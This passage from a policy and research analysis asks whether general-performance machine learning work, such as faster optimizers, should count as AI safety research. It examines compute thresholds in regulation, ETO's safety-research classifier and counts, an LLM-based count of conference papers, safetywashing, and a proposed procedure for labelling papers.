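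Better data efficiency could make developers more willing to filter training data strictly. A cautious filter removes a lot of harmless text along with the dangerous text, and developers who are running out of good text don't want to lose the harmless part. If the 5.17-fold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated held for large models, a developer could discard about 80% of its text and still match the standard recipe on general performance. It is very uncertain whether the gain would hold, because their experiments were small and used far more computation than usual.

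But the same efficiency could weaken the filter. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 dangerous documents and the filter catches 98% of them. A model that learns five times as much from each document might learn as much from the remaining 200 as an ordinary model would from 1,000. If fine-tuning also became five times as data-efficient, an attacker who now needs 300 million tokens would need 60 million. I find this a serious objection to the idea that data efficiency is good for filtering in general. The benefit depends on whether the filter becomes stricter faster than the model gets better at learning from the documents it misses.

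Some efficient architectures also make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, which would offset part of the gain from cheaper testing.

### Stronger models and more developers

Leading developers have evidently used efficiency gains mostly to train stronger models, rather than to spend less on the same ones. The fourfold yearly growth in pre-training computation that Kim and colleagues cite came while algorithms were also improving. When developers use the savings this way, the safety benefit of a cheaper method depends on whether tests and safeguards for the stronger models keep up.

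Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers, including smaller ones, reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level than before.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose that three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ training operations, that their budgets stay the same, and that methods become three times as efficient every year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations at first, the second developer can reach it after 2.1 years and the third after 4.2 years. But by the time the second developer can reach it, the first can train a model that would originally have taken 10²⁷ operations.

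The largest developer therefore meets a new danger first, and the others follow after a delay. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers have a particular responsibility to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and that governments should prepare defences for when those capabilities are widespread. During the delay, a protective technology can arrive before the dangerous one does, as Bostrom's principle recommends. Faster progress shortens the delay. At fourfold progress a year, the second developer would catch up after 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

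Small developers may catch up more slowly than this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over the older LSTM architecture grows with the amount of computation, so progress looks much slower in small models. A university with a small budget might get little from an advance that saves a leading company a great deal. A method like that of Kim and colleagues also suits developers with plenty of computation and little data.

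### Rules that depend on training computation

Some laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Computation is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a proxy for capability, and as methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

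Its rate of change is uncertain. The estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 implies a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, or about 2.2 times a year. At threefold a year, a round figure a little above both, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years.

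| Years from now | Operations needed at 2.2-fold progress a year | Operations needed at 3-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A model just over California's threshold today could therefore be matched within a year by one below it, and in two to three years by one below the EU's threshold. The thresholds would still cover the leading companies, whose budgets keep growing, but would miss more and more of the developers behind them.

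Lawmakers can respond by lowering the compute threshold, but the rules then also cover less capable models whose developers used computation inefficiently. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission revise its threshold and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it has to learn about the model by means other than the threshold.

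One optimizer makes little difference to any of these dates. At threefold progress a year, a speedup of 1.1 times equals about a month of progress, and a speedup of 1.4 times just under four months. For the same reason, a typical optimizer paper can do only limited good by making safety experiments cheaper. An architecture that changed how performance grows with computation, as the transformer did, would have a far larger effect on both the dates and the cost of safety experiments.

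## How a taxonomy can draw the line, and what it does to counts and funding

Counting optimizer papers as safety research can make the field look much larger, even if a typical one has little effect on safety. ETO's best-known statistic is that only about 2% of AI research is about safety. Because non-safety papers so outnumber safety papers, that figure depends heavily on how well ETO's classifier excludes them.

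### How ETO trained its classifier

According to ETO's *Documentation*, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because two people who each marked a random 30% of the articles as relevant would agree 58% of the time.

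ETO used its staff's labels mainly to develop rules and test the result, rather than to train the classifier directly. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety. Most of the rules looked for particular words in the title or abstract, or for a venue or a range of years. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that it kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of a rule's guesses had to be right. Software combined the rules' guesses into provisional labels, and ETO trained the classifier on those.

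In the test, the staff had also marked about 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research. The classifier found about 80% of the articles the staff had marked. Wrongly included and missed articles partly cancel out in a count, which would be about 10% too high (80 ÷ 73).

But the test articles weren't typical of AI research. ETO deliberately collected many of them from places where safety papers were likely to appear, and its published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety research. The whole AI literature has far more unrelated articles for every safety article, which gives the classifier more chances to admit one by mistake, but most of them are easier to reject than those in the test. The scores imply that the classifier wrongly admitted about 13% of the unrelated test articles. Its error rate across the whole literature must be lower, because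 it marks only a few percent of all articles as safety research. So the 73% could be too high or too low for the published counts, which ETO describes as estimates.

The scores also don't show how often the classifier counts an optimizer paper as safety research. An abstract might call a new optimizer "robust" because it still works when someone chooses the step size badly. A rule that looks for words might count that paper as safety research, even though a person would see that this kind of robustness has nothing to do with safety.

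### ETO's counts

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (inferred) | About 3% (inferred) |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. They report growth of 315% and 312% over their respective periods. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the 2019–2024 figures in 2026 without a total for safety, but the total can be estimated from the country tables. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. Likewise, it lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.8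 million AI articles.

The share probably hasn't risen as much as the table suggests. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the number of AI articles for 2017–2022 at about 1.2 million, and 30,000 is 2.5% of that. The underlying data also seems to have changed, since the American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the first release to 30% in the second even though the two cover five of the same six years. ETO's revisions to its database probably explain part of that drop.

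People have used the 2% figure to argue about money. Semafor reported it in April 2024 and wrote that the gap between safety research and AI research overall raised questions about public and private priorities. Its journalist thought politicians who cared about safety would probably achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. On that view, much of the other 98% also helps with safety, and a low figure is less alarming.

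### The count of conference papers

A newer count, in the 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrower definition and a different method. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It marked 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come.

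The model had to put each paper in one of four classes, using only the title and abstract:

- AI safety, which the team describes as "frontier & misalignment"
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

A paper on a faster optimizer or a more accurate classifier would normally belong under general capabilities. General reliability work has its own class, so it doesn't add to the safety count. But ETO counts explainability, bias and most kinds of robustness as safety research. For 2019–2024, the conference figures add up to 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, compared with roughly 3% in ETO's data. The two counts cover different literatures, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

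The team counts robustness to attacks as safety research. It sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains, and adversarial robustness was the largest in 2020–2022. Over the whole period, adversarial robustness has 298 papers, behind interpretability with 657 and alignment training with 457. How the team classifies these borderline subjects strongly affects the total. Without alignment training, which includes much of the work on learning from human feedback, the total would be 20% lower.

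The team revised its instructions to the model until the classifications seemed fair, and published its rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper. It also scored how central safety was to each safety paper, using a seven-point rubric. But it reports no error rate for the safety label. Someone could partly address this with modest effort by reading 200 of the 2,328 papers. If 90% of those were safety research, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way.

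Missed papers are much harder to find because they are scattered among the other 53,466. If someone read 300 of those and found no safety research, as many as 1% of the 53,466 could still be safety papers. That would be about 535 papers, or 23% of the reported total.

### What a small error does to the total

Suppose there are N papers, of which S are safety research. A classifier finds a share r of the safety papers and wrongly admits a share f of the others. The count is then

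rS + f(N − S)

If the conference team's 2,328 papers are the right ones, missing 2% of them would lower the count by 47, while wrongly including 2% of the other papers would raise it by 1,069, or 46%. The second error has a larger effect because there are 23 times as many papers outside the category as in it.

The effect on the trend is even larger.

| | Safety papers reported | With 2% of the others added | Share reported | Share with 2% added |
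|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 63 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 2026 | 999 | 1,219 | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| All years | 2,328 | 3,397 | 4.2% | 6.1% |

The reported share grew 25-fold. Mistakenly counting the extra papers as safety research would have reduced that growth to a little over fourfold, because in 2019 they would have outnumbered the real safety papers six to one.

The team's classifier can't have been that lenient in 2019, because it marked only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety research that year. Even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly included only about 0.3% of the papers. But a broader definition could change the count substantially. If one in twenty of the other papers proposed a general improvement to training, counting such work as safety research would more than double the total.

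ETO's count is similarly sensitive. Wrongly counting 2% of the other AI articles from 2019–2024 as safety research would add about 36,000 to a total of about 56,000. ETO also found nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI in those years. If a tenth of them reported more accurate diagnosis, and ETO counted those because missed diagnoses harm patients, its total would rise by more than a third.

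### Why researchers and companies want the label

These errors may not be random, because people sometimes gain from having their work called safety research. Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and describe three ways it happens.

One way to draw the line is by association. People tend to treat anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, even if it would look like ordinary capabilities work under other names. The conference team avoided this by having its classifier read only titles and abstracts. The team checked affiliations separately and found that only about 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Counting by association would therefore miss most of the safety papers and include some that don't belong.

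Another is public relations. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators can report safety scores that rise whenever a model gets more capable. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a bias benchmark. Some of its questions contain enough information to settle the answer. BBQ's creators included these questions for comparison, not to measure bias, but Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a safety result.

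Researchers may describe capabilities work as safety research in grant applications to get money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's exclusion guards against this, but a classifier that reads only abstracts can easily be misled, because researchers do much of their framing there.

Asking researchers to use safety metrics responsibly may not be enough. Ren and colleagues point out that early work on damaged images used metrics that controlled for a model's ordinary accuracy, but later researchers drifted toward metrics that didn't. They recommend designing metrics that can't be improved just by making a model more capable.

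### Reserving part of the budget for safety

Companies would have a stronger incentive to define safety research broadly if they had to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on it. In 2023, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on major AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A hypothetical company spends $900 million a year on AI research: $100 million on specified failures, $250 million on better optimizers and architectures, and $550 million on everything else. A target of spending a third of that budget on safety would require $300 million. If only work on specified failures counts, the company needs to spend another $200 million on it. If work on optimizers and architectures also counts, the company already spends $350 million and meets the target.

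The phrase "safety and ethical use" would cover fairness research, which the conference team puts in a separate class. It doesn't obviously cover optimizers, but a company could try to include them by arguing that more accurate models are safer. OpenAI made a narrower promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It is easier to check whether computing power went to one team than whether a whole budget went to "safety", though the company would still choose what the team worked on.

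Other proposals don't name a share. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is meant to encourage enough public and private investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Checking whether it has kept pace would require separate totals for safety and capabilities. If general performance research appeared in both, the safety total would rise whenever companies spent more on capabilities.

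The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) argues that safety's share of company research should be "very high", and tries to measure the current share. It used a language model to estimate, from titles alone, the probability that each of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was about safety. The share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. The post warns that this method gives every publication equal weight, and that Anthropic may just have begun to publish more about its products. A company could also publish many short safety posts while spending most of its money on training, so a budget rule would need spending records for each project.

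### Where existing taxonomies put the boundary

Taxonomies of safety research mostly leave general performance work out, but they do so for different reasons and disagree about its neighbours.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divide the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and what they call external safety. They focus on problems where greater capability is likely to reduce safety, or that are likely to get harder for other reasons. This criterion contains much of the differential test. A faster optimizer fits none of the four categories. Adversarial training falls under robustness, and calibration falls under monitoring because people need to know when to override a model.

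Some of their choices are surprising compared with ETO's. Their external safety category includes using AI to detect cyberattacks, since someone could break into the computers that run an AI system. ETO ordinarily excludes research that applies AI to problems in other fields, and gives intrusion detection as an example. ETO also excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, so its count would leave out most work on the differentially private training methods described earlier, although they prevent a specific harm.

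The research group Arb Research draws the line by intention in its 2025 review, which covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. This is close to the Safety Conception but covers a narrower range of harms. The review leaves out security and tests of general capabilities, though it includes defences against jailbreaks. Its largest category by number of people is "iterative alignment", or adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Arb Research estimates that this employs more than 500 people full time, mostly in the teams that turn pre-trained models into products. Hendrycks and Mazeika would want evidence that this work does more than make the models better at their tasks.

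Arb Research classifies research agendas, which may include dozens of papers. This suits readers who want to know what the field is working on, and it reduces the need to judge each researcher's motives. But an agenda can contain both safety research and general improvements. One agenda in the review is to find methods that improve both alignment and capabilities, so its papers could easily differ in what they mainly achieve.

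A taxonomy that consists only of topics can also be too broad, because headings such as "transfer learning", "fine-tuning" and "data management" cover a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Without a rule about what a paper has to show, an annotator could put almost any paper on data efficiency under one of them. The conference team has the opposite problem, because its classifier must assign each paper to a single class, even when the paper improves both performance and safety.

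### A procedure for sorting papers

A better procedure would keep the directness test's attention to subject matter, add the comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, and allow a paper to have two labels. It could work like this:

1. **Name the failure.** The annotator writes a sentence saying what a system does wrong and what harm could follow. "The model makes errors" is too general. "The model is confident about wrong diagnoses, so doctors don't check them" is specific enough.
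2. **Check the main result.** The annotator looks at what the researchers mainly measured. If it was the named failure, the paper is safety-targeted. A sentence about safety in the introduction doesn't count.
3. **Compare at equal capability.** The annotator looks for evidence that the failure became less common than in an equally capable model. If better general performance explains most of the improvement, the paper gets the general performance label as well.
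4. **Record the labels and a probability.** The paper is general performance, safety-targeted or both. The annotator also estimates the chance that the safety label is right, and notes whether anyone has made the comparison at equal capability.

A paper that doesn't improve performance or reduce a failure, such as a survey or a philosophical argument, would need another category. Annotators can often identify the failure and the main result from an abstract, but they will usually need the full paper for the comparison. For a large count, it would make sense to classify every abstract and read a random sample of papers in full.

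The table applies the procedure to a typical paper of each kind. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Paper | Failure addressed | Does the main result measure it? | Does the gain remain at equal capability? | Record | Chance it is safety-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster optimizer | None | No | Not applicable | General performance | Under 1% |
| Data-efficient architecture | None | No | Not applicable | General performance | Under 1% |
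| Worst-group training | Frequent errors on one group | Yes | Usually | Safety-targeted | 90% |
| Adversarial training | Inputs designed to fool the model | Yes | Usually | Safety-targeted | 80% |
| Calibration method | Unjustified confidence | Yes, with a suitable metric | Yes, on the same model | Safety-targeted | 90% |
| Learning from human feedback | Pursuing a badly specified goal | Partly | Often untested | Both | 60% |
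| Perception for a self-driving car | Missing people or signs | Sometimes | Often untested | General performance or both | 40% |

The main result of a paper on a faster optimizer is a lower loss for the same computation, so there is no failure to compare. The study of whether Muon makes models cope better with damaged inputs names and measures a failure, so it counts as safety-targeted. But its experiments didn't compare equally accurate models, so an annotator should probably record both labels and note the missing comparison.

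**Data-efficient architecture.** Reaching the same accuracy with less data doesn't by itself reduce a specified failure. If researchers showed that a walking robot learned not to fall after fewer slips, the paper would count as safety-targeted, and probably as general performance too.

The main result in a paper on worst-group training is usually accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy often stays the same or falls slightly, so better general performance can't explain the gain. The main doubt is about harm, because researchers often test these methods on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, where a mistake hurts nobody. Such a paper still counts as safety research because the same failure could hurt a patient whose X-ray has a misleading marking, but an annotator might reasonably be less certain.

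Adversarial training gives researchers a clear failure to measure, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attack recalculated for each model is better evidence than a fixed set of difficult images. The 80% for adversarial training is lower than the figure for worst-group training mainly because some people regard attacks as a security matter. A taxonomy can record that disagreement separately, since it isn't about general performance.

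A calibration method that adjusts one model's confidence and leaves its answers unchanged doesn't affect its capability, so any improvement is in calibration. An annotator would record a comparison of two models by their Brier scores differently, because those scores mostly track accuracy. An annotator who knew only that a paper was "about calibration" couldn't tell these cases apart.

Early work on learning from human feedback addressed a specific problem in alignment, but many papers now measure success by how often people prefer a model's answers. Ren and colleagues found correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% between capability and scores on two popular tests of this kind. A paper would deserve a more confident safety label if it showed that a model lied less or took fewer unauthorised actions at equal capability.

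For a self-driving car's perception system, a higher average score for recognising objects is general performance, even though the objects are on a road. A lower rate of missed pedestrians at night is safety-targeted, and the paper may need both labels if the system got better at seeing everything. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that stop signs can appear tilted, on a shirt or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. These signs are a good test because a system could get all of them wrong and its average score on ordinary signs would hardly change.

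An annotator's probabilities can also make the count more accurate. If there were ten papers of each kind in the table, the expected number of safety papers would be the sum of their probabilities, or about 36. Rounding each probability to yes or no, as the blog post on company research does, would give 40. The sum has a weakness, though, because the uncertainty about each paper isn't independent of the others. If the field decided that learning from human feedback wasn't safety research, all ten of those papers would leave the count.

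If annotators gave each of the 53,466 other conference papers a 2% chance of being safety research, the expected count would rise by the same 1,069 as before. Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance by reading an abstract, so it would be better to estimate the probability from a carefully checked sample.

### When the tests disagree

The directness test and the differential test give the same result for most cases in the table. Both exclude the typical optimizer and the typical data-efficient architecture, and include worst-group training and a properly measured calibration method. Their results differ mainly for work that reduces a real failure by making a model better in general.

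The car that detects more pedestrians at night passes the directness test. It may fail the differential test if an equally accurate system would have detected just as many. A paper on a faster optimizer that also made models more robust could fail the directness test and pass the differential one. Papers on learning from human feedback can pass or fail either test. If a taxonomy records the comparison at equal capability separately, people can use the same data with different definitions. Someone interested in road deaths could include the car, and a charity looking for work that wouldn't happen anyway could leave it out.

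Whether to include a doubtful paper also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the paper is safety research, A the cost of wrongly including it and B the cost of wrongly leaving it out. Including it is the better choice when

p > A / (A + B)

A charity with little money might consider funding a performance project by mistake three times as bad as missing a safety project, since companies would probably have paid for the performance project anyway. Its threshold would then be 75%, which excludes the typical paper on human feedback. For a funder like the UK's AI Security Institute, which reads every application anyway, missing a good proposal might be four times as bad as reading a weak one. Its threshold would then be 20%, and it would read even the paper on perception.

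For published statistics, wrongly including papers is usually a greater danger than wrongly excluding them, because there are so many non-safety papers that could be miscounted. An inflated count could lead a government to believe that safety research was already well funded, or let a company meet a spending target with work it was going to do anyway. But a count that is too strict could make a field look more neglected than it is, and researchers working on robustness or calibration might lose safety grants that their work deserved.

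Leaving out a typical optimizer paper does less harm than either of these. Companies will develop and use faster optimizers whatever label the research has. If an optimizer turned out to prevent a serious failure, a later paper that measured the effect would count as safety research, though the original would not. The inventors might find that unfair, but developers would still benefit from the optimizer.
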